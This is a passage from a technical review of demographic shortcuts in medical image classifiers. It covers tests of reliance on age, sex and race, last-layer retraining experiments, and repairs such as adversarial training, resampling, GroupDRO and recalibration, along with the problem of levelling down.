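Erasure reduced accuracy in all 12 settings, but matching the patients removed all or nearly all of the loss. Sharma concludes that a shortcut best explains each loss, with no detectable overlap. Matching on sex as well as age mattered because, for the enlarged heart, matching on age alone left a small loss that looked like shared biology but came from sex.

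Sharma checked the test on constructed cases with known answers. For one retinal model, choosing younger healthy patients for comparison raised the ordinary loss from 0.030 to 0.058 but barely changed the extra loss after matching on age. Shifting ill patients' features in the direction of older age, to imitate an overlap, produced an extra loss, as expected.

The test is not very sensitive, though, and could miss a modest overlap. In one artificial overlap, removing age and sex caused a loss of 0.125 in the full data but only 0.007 in the matched test, because the classifier rebuilt much of the lost signal from related features. With one retinal model, the test also misclassified an artificial age shortcut as an overlap in three of six trials, with false losses of up to 0.005. Sharma therefore treats 0.005 as the smallest loss the test can resolve.

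A shortcut in Sharma's sense is also not always a fault. Glaucoma becomes more common with age, so some use of age may be legitimate. The test removes the association between age and disease, so it cannot show whether that association would hold at another hospital. The PAPILA collection is a clearer case of a fault, because its healthy patients are unusually young. Among its healthy eyes, the ten with the highest glaucoma scores came from people who were on average 15 years older than the people with the ten lowest-scoring eyes, although a central measure of glaucoma damage was similar in both sets.

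Sharma tested age and sex, not race, and the main results apply to small classifiers on frozen features. The same is true of the networks that Kim and colleagues and Askari and Golnari studied. Hospitals would often use a model whose extractor had been trained further, which can change how much the model relies on age. When Sharma trained the last few layers of one retinal model on PAPILA, its AUROC stayed about the same, but the correlation between glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50. On the larger ODIR-5K collection, the correlation rose only from 0.11 to about 0.15, while AUROC improved from 0.83 to 0.91.

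### Why the evidence differs for age, sex and race

The evidence that classifiers rely on group information is strongest for age, because methods with different weaknesses give the same result. Age affects both how often people have these diseases and how their bodies look, so it is unsurprising that a classifier would use it. It is still uncertain how much of this use is a fault.

A model can encode a patient's sex almost perfectly without relying on it heavily to predict disease. Kim and colleagues found almost no use of sex, while Sharma found small sex shortcuts for an enlarged heart and, in one retinal model, for glaucoma. These results can both be right, because an average over ten findings could hide reliance on sex in one or two of them.

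It is harder to tell whether disease models use race. Brown and colleagues found a positive result for error rates in networks trained end to end, while Kim and colleagues found a near-zero result for AUROC in small classifiers on frozen features. Both results could hold for the same classifier if race shifted its scores slightly, moving some patients across the threshold while barely changing their ranking.

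The racial gaps that Lotfinia and colleagues found do not show whether the classifiers use race either, since differences in illness or labels could also produce them. When they compared patients of similar age within the same hospital and X-ray view, the gap in false alarms was still significant for 88 of 117 classifiers, so age and view do not fully explain it. The gap was similar with an untrained extractor, but the final layer could still be relying on race, because a probe can predict race from untrained features with an AUROC of about 0.7.

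### An experiment that could settle reliance on race

The most direct experiment would change whatever reveals race in an X-ray, leave the disease as it is, and see whether the disease score changes. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment that changes the X-ray view instead of race. The researchers used a generative model to redraw each image as if it had been taken from the other side, then checked whether a classifier's output changed. This can expose a shortcut even when the test data contain the same bias as the training data.

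Race is much harder to edit than the view, because no one knows exactly which features reveal it. A model that redrew an image to change the apparent race might also change the signs of disease, in which case the experiment could not separate the effects of the two. *RoentMod* (2025), which presents a chest X-ray editor, notes that an earlier editor produced accurate images but also invented details, and that no radiologists had evaluated its output.

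Researchers can test this without editing by comparing patients who fit the usual pattern with patients who do not. *DDxBasis* (2026) does this for features such as the X-ray view. It calculates one AUROC for ill patients from the group where the disease is common against healthy patients from the group where it is rare, and another with the groups swapped. In the two-hospital example, the group-using classifier would score 0.96 on the first comparison and 0.64 on the second, while the group-blind one would score 0.80 on both.

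A difference between the two figures does not show what caused it. *DDxBasis* reports a difference of 0.046 for X-rays that were slightly rotated, which leaves black corners in the image. The difference persisted, at 0.051, after the researchers filled in the corners, so the classifier had been responding to something else in those images. With race, it could be responding to milder disease in one group.

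A training experiment could separate these explanations even if no one knows what reveals race in the X-rays. Researchers would train three sets of networks on equal numbers of X-rays from the same hospital. The disease would be more common in White patients in the first set's training data, equally common in Black and White patients in the second's, and more common in Black patients in the third's. Age, sex, view and disease severity would be as similar as possible throughout. Researchers would then test all the networks on the same patients, whose diagnoses had been confirmed by something other than the original reports, such as CT scans.

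Every network would be tested on the same patients with the same labels, so neither could explain a difference between the networks. If the gap in error rates reversed when the training pattern reversed, the networks would be relying on race or on something that stands in for it. A gap that stayed the same would come from the patients, their labels or the difficulty of their images. Brown and colleagues did much of this for age with their balanced and biased data, and Zech and colleagues did it for hospitals. To learn how much an ordinary classifier relies on race, researchers would also need to train networks on the hospital's real mix of patients and compare them with the networks trained on balanced data.

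## Can a model that relies on a group cue still recognise the right one?

The first two views disagree about whether a classifier that relies on a patient's group can still recognise the disease. To find out, researchers can tune the classifier briefly on data in which the group does not predict the disease, then check whether its errors fall. If they do, the classifier was probably already capable of the task, as *Goal Misgeneralization* defines "capable". Researchers have often run this test on photographs of birds and faces, but seldom on medical images.

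### Waterbirds and CelebA

Most of these experiments use two image collections, each with a known misleading cue. To make Waterbirds, researchers pasted photographs of birds onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and in training 95% of each kind appear on the matching background. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities, which the classifier has to label as blond or not blond. Women account for 94% of the blond people, so a classifier can use gender as a demographic shortcut. The group sizes come from *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2022).

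| Collection | Group | Training images | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73% |
| Waterbirds | Landbird on water | 184 | 4% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on land | 56 | 1% |
| Waterbirds | Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22% |
| CelebA | Non-blond woman | 71,629 | 44% |
| CelebA | Non-blond man | 66,874 | 41% |
| CelebA | Blond woman | 22,880 | 14% |
| CelebA | Blond man | 1,387 | 1% |

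The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, which is the model's accuracy on whichever of the four groups it classifies least accurately. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained ordinary networks on Waterbirds and CelebA. On Waterbirds, average accuracy was 98.1% but worst-group accuracy was only 74.9%. On CelebA, the figures were 95.3% and 46.9%.

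### Refitting the final layer

Kirichenko and colleagues then tested whether the networks had learned the right features despite these errors.

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on the unbalanced training set.
2. From a separate set of images, take everyone in the smallest group and an equal number from each of the other three. This gives about 530 images for Waterbirds and 730 for CelebA.
3. Freeze the feature extractor and record its features for each of these images.
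4. Discard the old final layer and fit a new one to the recorded features, with a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero.
5. Repeat the fit on ten random balanced samples and average the weights.
6. Compare worst-group accuracy on test images before and after.

In the balanced set, background and gender do not predict the label, so relying on them would not help the new layer predict it. The table compares this procedure with several alternatives.

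| Training | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| Ordinary training, then a new final layer | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Whole network from scratch on the balanced images only | 35.6% | 77.8% |
| New final layer on a network trained only on everyday photographs | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| Ordinary training from random weights | 6.9% | 39.8% |
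| Ordinary training from random weights, then a new final layer | 53.9% | 85.0% |

The refitted networks did much better than networks trained from scratch on the same balanced images, so they already had most of the ability they needed. The evidence is less clear for hair colour, because an untrained network could learn much of that task from a few hundred balanced images.

The networks could still recognise the right cue even when their training data included no exceptions to the pattern. Kirichenko and colleagues removed the two small groups from the Waterbirds training set and blond men from the CelebA training set. After the refit, worst-group accuracy rose from 31.9% to 89.9% on Waterbirds and from 21.7% to 89.0% on CelebA.

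They also found that an ordinary Waterbirds network could recognise the birds without any tuning. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, its worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. Before conversion to a probability, the network's output for a full picture was close to the sum of its outputs for the bird alone and the background alone. The group-using classifier in the two-hospital example works similarly, since multiplying odds is the same as adding their logarithms. In both cases, one term can be right while the other pushes the total to the wrong side of the threshold.

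Much of the networks' ability to recognise birds came from earlier training on everyday photographs. Izmailov and colleagues took a large network already trained on a collection that included many of the Waterbirds species, and fitted only a new final layer. Worst-group accuracy was 94.0%, compared with 94.3% when they first trained the whole network on Waterbirds. They conclude that Waterbirds is a poor measure of what a network learns from biased data. CelebA is a better measure because training on it improved the results for every network they tried.

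In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found that the refit improved worst-group accuracy mainly when its images were better balanced between groups than the training set, and did not help when the balance was the same. Their experiments did not support their initial suspicion that the refit helped because the network had not been trained on the new images. Because balance matters, a refit on a hospital's ordinary mix of patients would be a poor test of whether a classifier can recognise disease. Lotfinia and colleagues fitted their 117 final layers on such a mix, so the racial gaps they found do not show that the ability to recognise disease was missing.

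### When the right feature is weak or mixed with the cue

Refitting works less well when the misleading cue predicts the label almost perfectly in training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks to sort handwritten digits into five classes and varied how often a digit's colour matched its class.

| Colour matches class | Worst-group accuracy before refit | Worst-group accuracy after refit |
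|---|---|---|
| 80% | 85.1% | 93.8% |
| 90% | 66.0% | 92.6% |
| 95% | 40.8% | 91.6% |
| 99.5% | 0.0% | 80.4% |
| 100% | 0.0% | 77.3% |

A network trained with no link between colour and class reached 94.5%. The networks seem to have learned the shapes less well when colour was almost always enough, but they still learned something about them.

A successful refit does not prove that the network learned the right feature in training. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network only to tell a handwritten 0 from a 1, then fitted a new final layer to tell coats from dresses. Accuracy was 92.1%, although the network had never seen clothing before the refit. A refit to tell cars from trucks reached only 61.4%. Other networks were trained on images that paired a digit with an item of clothing or a vehicle. If the digit had always given the right answer in training, these networks did no better after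 a refit than the one trained on digits alone. The refit may have reused features learned for digits. Glocker and colleagues similarly found that probes could predict race even from an untrained network.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for when a network learns the misleading cue faster than the right feature early in training:

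*s* × (2*α* − 1) > *c*

Here *s* is the strength of the cue, *c* is the strength of the right feature, and *α* is the share of training images in which the cue agrees with the label. In Waterbirds *α* is 0.95, so the background meets the condition if it is at least about 1.1 times as strong as the bird. Based on the rates of pleural effusion among White and Black patients in CheXpert, *α* for race would be about 0.54 if there were as many White patients as Black and as many ill patients as healthy. Race would then have to be about 12 times as strong as the signs of effusion. If the condition applies to X-ray classifiers, race is unlikely to keep them from learning the disease.

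A refit can also fail because the network has mixed the right feature with the cue. Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, studied images that joined a photograph, the right feature, to a digit, the cue. They replaced each half in turn and measured how much the output changed. The photograph accounted for 69.9% of the total change in an ordinary network, 81.6% after a refit, and 95.6% in a network trained on data where the digit did not help predict the label.

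Chew and Wang traced the problem to a step just before the final layer. Each of the network's feature detectors produces a grid of values, one for each part of the image, and many detectors responded to the digit in one place and the photograph in another. The network then averaged each grid into a single number, which mixed the two responses. When they replaced this average with one that learned which places to emphasise, and fitted it together with a new final layer, the photograph's share rose to 95.2%. The network had kept the information about the photograph, but refitting the final layer alone could not separate it from the digit.

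Their method might help when the cue is a chest drain, which occupies one part of an X-ray. It would probably help less when the cue is race, because networks can recognise race from almost any part of the image.

### Tests on medical images

Refitting a classifier can raise its worst-group accuracy even if it recognises the disease poorly. Suppose developers refit the final layer of the group-using classifier from the two-hospital example on equal numbers of ill and healthy patients from each group, so that it no longer starts from low odds of disease in group B. The table compares the refitted classifier, at a threshold of 0.5, with one that recognises the sign poorly in group B, detecting it in 60% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones.

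| Results in group B | Recognises the sign: before | Recognises the sign: after | Recognises it poorly: before | Recognises it poorly: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 100% | 20% | 100% | 40% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Lower of the two accuracies | 0% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| AUROC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Both classifiers miss fewer ill patients after the refit, but the second is still only slightly better than guessing. Researchers therefore need to check false alarms and the AUROC within each group, as well as missed cases.

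This problem affects a test on skin images in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2023). In the training data, 46% of the benign images showed a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones did. The researchers created the missing group by adding patches to malignant images, and refitted the final layer on a balanced set.

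| Test images | Accuracy before refit | Accuracy after refit |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, patch added | 65.0% | 98.6% |
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100% | 95.8% |

The refit seems to have restored the classifier's ability to recognise cancer in images without a patch, but the classifier also misclassified many more benign ones as malignant. The average of its accuracies on malignant and benign images without a patch rose only from 79.3% to 81.8%. Much of the change probably came from the higher share of malignant images, which was 12% in the training set and half in the refit set. The high accuracy on malignant images with a patch is also doubtful, because the new layer may have learned to recognise the patches that the researchers added.

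Le and colleagues also examined individual features. Some responded only to the lesion, some responded only to the patch, and others switched from the lesion to the patch when a patch was present. The refit kept some of these mixed features, so the classifier still relied partly on patches.

Izmailov and colleagues ran a similar test for collapsed lungs, using the NIH X-rays, in which many of the affected patients have a chest drain. The refit raised AUROC for patients without a drain only from 0.688 to 0.716. But the researchers had no images labelled as showing a drain without a collapsed lung, so they could not balance the refit set, and the drain still predicted disease in it. The new layer could therefore still reduce its error by relying on the drain, so the small gain does not show whether the network could recognise an untreated collapsed lung.

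Mottez, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test for race, sex and age in *From Detection to Mitigation*. They froze a DenseNet-121 trained on CheXpert and replaced its final layer with XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. This narrowed the gaps between groups for four conditions. The gaps also narrowed on MIMIC-CXR when the researchers chose the new classifier's training images in stages, favouring images with uncertain predictions. An ordinary linear final layer narrowed the gaps by sex and age but was less effective for race.

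These results suggest that the frozen features contained enough information for fairer predictions, but they are weak evidence about whether the model kept the ability to recognise the right cue. The final version used 35,000 images, too many to count as brief tuning, and XGBoost can combine features in ways that the original layer could not. The researchers also measured performance with the area under the precision-recall curve, which tends to be higher in groups where the disease is more common. In CheXpert, 18.3% of Black patients and 11.5% of White patients have an enlarged heart, so the two groups' scores could differ even if the classifier recognised the condition equally well in both.

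Their one example with error rates shows a small change. Among women with pleural effusion, the largest racial gap in missed cases fell from 2.3 to 1.0 percentage points. White women had the highest rate of missed cases both before and after.

None of these medical studies compares a refit on a small balanced set of patients with a network trained from scratch on the same images. But classifiers without any tuning provide some evidence. Lotfinia and colleagues found roughly similar AUROCs across racial groups. A race cue cannot help a classifier rank patients of the same race, so this suggests that classifiers can recognise disease in all of the groups. Sharma's matched tests suggest the same for age and sex, since erasing both barely reduced accuracy.

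### Changing the prompt

Prompting is an even quicker way to tune vision-language models, because it does not change the model's parameters. Users can reword the question or add a few labeled examples. If a new prompt narrowed the gap between groups by improving results for the worse-off group, the model must already have had most of the ability needed for those better results.

In *BiasICL*, Xu, Janizek and colleagues (2025) added examples to prompts for GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models have since replaced all three. The models had to recognise skin cancer in photographs of lesions and collapsed lungs on X-rays. The skin test set contained 104 images, with cancer equally common in lighter and darker skin.

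Without examples, GPT-4o predicted cancer about equally often in lighter and darker skin. After it received examples in which cancer was equally common in both groups, it predicted cancer about 10 percentage points more often in darker skin. Gemini began with a difference of about 20 points, which shrank modestly as the researchers added examples. On X-rays, neither model's predictions differed much between men and women, with or without examples. The researchers left out Claude's X-ray results because it often declined to answer.

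Examples also raised GPT-4o's F1 score for darker skin but lowered it for lighter skin, whether the examples showed darker skin, lighter skin or both. The model was therefore not simply learning what cancer looks like in an unfamiliar group.

A prompt can create a demographic shortcut. When the examples in the prompt showed more disease in one group, most of the models predicted more disease in that group. The difference reached about 30 percentage points between skin tones, but only about 10 between men and women on X-rays. Xu and colleagues suggest that the effect was larger for skin tone because the models recognised it much more reliably than they recognised sex from an X-ray. They could not test race, because all three models refused to identify it.

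The wording of a prompt can also have large effects. Fay, Delbrouck and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, used a medical model called MedImageInsight to find pneumonia on chest X-rays, and report that the share of cases it detected differed by up to 56% depending on the prompt's wording. One failed prompt is therefore little evidence that a model lacks an ability. Combining several prompts and image features gave more accurate results across sex, age and race groups than a newly trained final layer did, but the gaps between groups may not have narrowed.

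Light fine-tuning may draw out findings that a model otherwise omits for some groups. *FairLLaVA* (2026) gives examples in which LLaVA-Rad, a model that writes about chest X-rays, mentioned an important condition in a patient from one group but not in a patient from another. After fine-tuning designed to reduce its reliance on group membership, the model mentioned the condition more consistently. These are selected examples, and the fine-tuning may have taught the model something new. There is still little evidence that changing the prompt alone can reliably narrow the gaps between groups.

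### What a positive or negative result would mean

Suppose a brief refit on balanced data gave a classifier low false-positive and false-negative rates in the disadvantaged group, and training from scratch on the same images did not. The classifier would then probably have learned to recognise the disease in that group before the refit. This would support the second view's claim that the ability was intact, but not its claim that the classifier had learned a proxy goal. The result would also fit the third view, because a classifier that had correctly learned the training hospital's disease rates would change its scores in the same way after the refit.

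A negative result is harder to interpret. The classifier may never have learned the right feature, as the first view suggests, or the final layer may be unable to separate that feature from the cue. Poor labels or disease that is harder to see in one group could give the same result. Researchers could test some of these explanations by training a new network on plenty of balanced data with reliable labels. If it recognised the disease much better in that group, the original network had probably failed to learn something that was visible in the images. If it did no better, the images might not show the disease clearly enough.

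Networks trained on the same data can also differ in how well they recognise the right cue. When Kirichenko and colleagues changed the training settings on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy ranged from 24.1% to 76.5% before the refit but only from 88.0% to 93.1% after it. The settings affected how the networks weighted the bird and the background much more than how well they could recognise the bird.

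Chance differences in training can also affect which cue a model follows. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, changing only the random seed, which set their starting weights and training mazes. When the agents then had to choose between a green line and a yellow gem, many usually went to the line and others to the gem, and most still moved through the maze skilfully. The same test might therefore give different results on two X-ray classifiers with the same design and training data.

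The answer may also differ between race and age. Classifiers can probably still recognise disease in every racial group, but they rank older patients less accurately than younger ones. Refitting only the starting odds for each age group would not correct that.

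## Which repair each view calls for

A repair that suits one cause of unequal errors may do nothing for another. If a network cannot recognise a disease in group B, changing the decision threshold will not enable it to do so. If a fifth of the ill patients in group B are labelled healthy, a network with better features may learn to miss them too. The table lists the repairs for each diagnosis and the result developers should expect if the diagnosis is right.

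| Diagnosis | Repairs | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Bad feature | More varied images, distorted training images, features that carry less group information | AUROC rises within the disadvantaged group |
| Proxy goal | Training or tuning on cases where the group cue and the sign of disease disagree | Error rates change, but AUROC within each group hardly does |
| Labels or patient population | New labels, a better target, recalibration to local prevalence | Scores match confirmed disease rates in each group |

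### Changing the features

Distorting the training images is the easiest of these repairs to apply, because it needs no record of anyone's race, sex or age. Wang and colleagues rotated chest X-rays by up to 90 degrees, slanted them by up to 45 degrees, shrank them to as little as 40% of their size, and bent them with a fisheye effect centred on a random point.

Distortion might force the network to find signs of disease that survive changes in the image, which would repair a bad feature, or it might hide the group cue, which would remove a proxy. The X-ray results don't fit either explanation well. AUROC for disease fell slightly, from 0.744 to 0.724, so the networks had not become better at recognising disease. Distortion did make race harder to recognise, with AUROC for networks trained to do so falling from about 0.95 to between 0.71 and 0.83, yet the racial gap in error rate only went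 from 0.055 to 0.052. Sex remained almost as easy to recognise as before (0.986 against 0.992), but the gap between the sexes shrank by a larger proportion, from 0.027 to 0.021. If hiding the group had narrowed the gaps, the racial gap would more likely have shrunk by the larger proportion. All these changes are small compared with the uncertainty, since the interval for the original racial gap runs from 0.010 to 0.100.

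Adversarial training tries to remove group information from the features directly. The best-known version, DANN, comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), which describes how to make a classifier trained on one kind of data work on another. A DANN has one feature extractor and two final layers. One layer predicts the label, and the other predicts which collection the image came from. To remove a demographic shortcut, developers make that other layer predict the patient's group instead. The loss then has two parts:

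*E* = *L*<sub>disease</sub> − *λ* × *L*<sub>group</sub>

Each *L* is an average cross-entropy, and *λ* sets how much the group loss matters. Training adjusts the group layer's weights to lower *L*<sub>group</sub>, and the extractor's weights to lower *E*, which means lowering the disease loss while raising the group loss. Ideally, the resulting features predict disease but let the group layer do no better than chance. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) explains how to train both parts at once. A "gradient reversal layer" between the extractor and the group layer passes the features forward unchanged, but multiplies the gradient by −*λ* on its way back. Brown and colleagues used the same kind of reversal in their shortcut test.

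Petersen and colleagues pointed out that features containing no information about the group cannot predict a disease well if its prevalence differs between groups. The adversarial method tested in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* is therefore designed to make scores independent of the group only among patients with the same label.

Adversarial training can also fail to remove the group information. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Sun, Li and Sun, 2026) compared several repairs on 34,809 CheXpert images, using eight groups defined by age, sex and ethnicity. After DANN training, a small neural network could still predict sex from the disease features with 86.0% accuracy, compared with 86.2% after ordinary training. The gap in error rates was 15.7 percentage points after DANN training and 15.4 after ordinary training. Since most of the group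 information remained, this result does not show whether removing it would have helped.

Sun and colleagues' own method separates the two kinds of information instead of only trying to delete one. It works as follows:

1. A single extractor feeds two small sets of features. Training makes one set predict disease and the other predict age, sex and ethnicity.
2. One penalty discourages correlations between the two sets, calculated separately among ill and healthy patients. Another applies when patients who are close together in the demographic features are also close together in the disease features.
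3. A further term pulls together the disease features of patients who have the same diagnosis and a similar form of it, especially if they differ in age, sex or ethnicity. To judge similarity, the network learns three typical patterns for ill patients and three for healthy ones.
4. After training, developers discard the demographic features.

The gap in error rates, averaged over four labels, fell from 15.4 to 10.9 points, while AUROC fell only from 0.838 to 0.834. Both the penalties and the pulling together seem to matter. Without the penalties, the gap was 17.7 points, larger than after ordinary training.

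To measure how much demographic structure remained, the researchers trained a reference network to predict age, sex and ethnicity. They then calculated the similarity *S* between its features and a disease classifier's features, which is high when both networks treat the same pairs of patients as alike. Their measure, DRAR, is the proportional fall in this similarity:

DRAR = (*S*<sub>ordinary</sub> − *S*) / *S*<sub>ordinary</sub>

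The new method scored 59%, compared with 21% for DANN. But the new method seems to have rearranged the group information more than it removed it. A small neural network could still predict sex from the disease features with 82.5% accuracy, and the network's accuracy in predicting age and ethnicity fell by only about three points each.

### Adding cases that contradict the proxy

If a network relies on a proxy, it needs more training cases in which the proxy gives the wrong answer. In the two-hospital example, these are the ill patients in group B and the healthy patients in group A. Resampling gives these cases more influence. Developers sort the training images by group and label, which gives four sets here, and make the sets count equally. They can subsample, randomly discarding images until every set is the size of the smallest, or reweight, multiplying the penalty for each image by a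 number that is larger for smaller sets.

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, found that these simple methods matched the best complex methods and trained faster. For large networks, subsampling may be safer than reweighting. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that making a network larger increased its worst-group error with reweighting but reduced it with subsampling.

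For every 1,000 patients per group, the training hospital in the example has 400 ill and 600 healthy patients in group A, and 100 ill and 900 healthy patients in group B. Subsampling keeps 100 patients from each of these four sets. Half the patients in each group are now ill, so the odds of disease before looking at the image are 1. The sign multiplies the odds by 4, which gives a score of 0.80 in either group. Patients without the sign score 0.20. Knowing the group no longer lowers the penalty, so training no longer favours using the group. At the new hospital, with a threshold of 0.5, the classifier misses 50 of the 250 ill patients in group B instead of all of them.

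This repair discards 1,600 of the 2,000 patients. It also raises wrong decisions at the training hospital from 300 to 400, and the scores no longer match the disease rates at either hospital.

Balancing the groups' sizes would change nothing, because Groups A and B are already the same size. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* tested this weaker kind of balancing, which can help a group with too few examples but does not change differences in prevalence.

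GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) changes the weights during training instead of fixing them in advance. Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images, while GroupDRO minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min<sub>*θ*</sub> max<sub>*g*</sub> *L*<sub>*g*</sub>(*θ*)

Here *θ* stands for all the network's parameters and *L*<sub>*g*</sub> for the average loss in group *g*. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, give an efficient algorithm:

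1. Give every group the same weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Pick a group, draw training images from it and calculate their loss.
3. Multiply the group's weight by a number that grows exponentially with that loss, then rescale all the weights to add up to 1.
4. Update the network, taking a larger step if the group's weight is larger. Return to step 2.

The choice of groups matters as much for GroupDRO as it does for resampling. In the two-hospital example, GroupDRO would reach the same scores as resampling if developers used the four combinations of group and label, because the loss is then 0.50 in all four. If they used only groups A and B, the shortcut would remain, since a network that recognises the group can minimise both groups' losses by using the shortcut.

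Another problem is that large networks can fit every training image, including those from the worst group. On CelebA, both ordinary training and GroupDRO reached nearly 100% worst-group accuracy on the training images but only 41.1% on new ones. Sagawa and colleagues then added a strong penalty on large weights, which stopped the networks from fitting the training data perfectly. Worst-group accuracy on new images rose to 86.7% with GroupDRO but fell to 37.8% with ordinary training. In a separate comparison on CelebA, worst-group accuracy was 88.9% with GroupDRO and 83.3% with equal sampling from each group.

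The advantage is less clear on chest X-rays. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* found that GroupDRO was not significantly better for the worst group than balancing group sizes, although it defined the groups by race, sex or age alone. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, GroupDRO reduced the gap in error rates to 12.4 points, compared with 14.3 for resampling, but its AUROC was lower (0.821 against 0.831).

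Developers who think the network already detects the disease can save effort by refitting only its final layer on a balanced set of cases, as in the experiments on birds and faces.

### Correcting the labels and the scores

Neither resampling nor GroupDRO corrects a wrong label. For *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, a radiologist read 1,200 Boston reports that the CheXpert software had labeled "No Finding" and agreed with 64.1% of the labels, though without seeing the X-rays. The software's accuracy did not differ significantly by sex or race, but it was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40. New labels should therefore narrow age gaps more than racial ones, and they did when Khosravi and colleagues relabeled the Boston collection with a language model.

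The same researchers compared the classifier's scores with outcomes that do not depend on how anyone reads the X-ray, such as length of hospital stay. Among patients with the same "No Finding" score, the share with long stays differed considerably by age. This could mean that the labels are less reliable for some ages, or only that hospitals care for older patients differently. If the target itself is a poor measure, as cost was of medical need, developers have to replace it.

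When the labels are right but disease rates differ between hospitals, the repair is to recalibrate. For each group, a hospital can convert a score to odds and adjust it:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease here ÷ odds of disease at the training hospital)

The odds of disease were 0.67 in group A and 0.11 in group B at the training hospital, but they are 0.33 in both groups at the new hospital. The new hospital therefore halves the predicted odds for patients in group A and triples them for patients in group B. A patient with the sign now scores 0.57 in either group, which is correct. The table compares the repairs at the new hospital, for 1,000 patients per group and a threshold of 0.5.

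| Repair to the group-using classifier | Score with the sign, A | Score with the sign, B | Ill patients missed, A | Ill patients missed, B | Wrong decisions (of 2,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | 0.31 | 50 | 250 | 450 |
| Resampling by group and label | 0.80 | 0.80 | 50 | 50 | 400 |
| Recalibration to overall prevalence | 0.73 | 0.31 | 50 | 250 | 450 |
| Recalibration to each group's prevalence | 0.57 | 0.57 | 50 | 50 | 400 |

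Adjusting for overall prevalence does nothing, because 25% of patients are ill at each hospital. Adjusting for prevalence within each group works, but only if the hospital knows each patient's group and how common the disease is in that group. A hospital that doesn't know each patient's group could start from the resampled classifier instead. The odds of disease in its training data were 1 in both groups, so multiplying everyone's odds by 0.33 gives the correct 0.57.

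The training hospital would have to lower its threshold. Recalibration would not help there, because the scores already match the disease rates.

### When different views lead to the same repair

More varied or better balanced data is a sensible step on all three views, so developers can't tell the cause just from the fact that it worked. Checking what changed tells them more. If AUROC rises within group B, the network has probably learned to recognise the disease better, which suggests the problem was a bad feature. If AUROC stays the same while the balance of missed cases and false alarms shifts, the network could probably recognise the disease before the data changed, and refitting the final layer should work about as well as retraining the whole network.

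That still leaves the proxy goal and the data as possible causes. To tell them apart, researchers could compare the unrepaired classifier's scores in group B with both the original labels and confirmed diagnoses from the training hospital. If the scores match the diagnoses, the classifier has learned the real disease rates there, and hospitals with other rates need to recalibrate. If they match the labels but not the diagnoses, the error comes from the labels. If they are lower than both, the network relies too heavily on group membership, and the right repair is to train it on cases that contradict the proxy.

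Without confirmed diagnoses, resampling can hide a labeling problem. Suppose 125 of every 1,000 patients in group B are ill, but doctors miss 25 of them at random. After resampling, a patient in group B with the sign would score 0.79, almost the same as the 0.80 in group A. The repair would look as successful as it would with correct original labels.

### Making groups equal by making care worse

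Critics point out that these methods can equalize error rates by making results worse for one group or both, which philosophers and lawyers call levelling down. *Leveling Down in Computer Vision* (Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues, 2022) compared common methods on CelebA, with men and women as the groups. The methods narrowed the gap in detection rates but lowered accuracy for both groups, including the one that started worse off.

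This can happen because a useless classifier can have equal error rates. One that calls everyone healthy misses 100% of ill patients in every group. Zietlow and colleagues argue that large networks are especially prone to the problem. These networks fit their training images almost perfectly, which leaves hardly any gap between groups for a fairness penalty to correct. The gap appears only on new images, where the network generalises worse for one group than for the other.

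*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) attributes levelling down to the practice of maximising accuracy while enforcing equality. Suppose 25% of each group at a hospital is ill, and a classifier flags 80% of ill patients and 20% of healthy ones in group A, but 60% and 10% in group B. The hospital wants equal detection rates and has no better classifier. It could randomly flag half of the cleared patients in group B, which would find 50 more ill people per 1,000 patients in that group but raise about 338 more false alarms. Or it could randomly clear a quarter of the flagged patients in group A, which would miss 50 more ill people per 1,000 but spare about 38 healthy ones a false alarm. The change to group A adds far fewer errors overall, so maximising accuracy would lead to that change, although it helps no one in group B.

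*Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* found levelling down in medical images. It tested three methods that penalize unequal error rates, gradually increasing the penalty. With a large enough penalty, the gaps between racial groups disappeared, but AUROC dropped considerably and calibration worsened. No setting improved AUROC for any group, and any gain in detection came with more false alarms.

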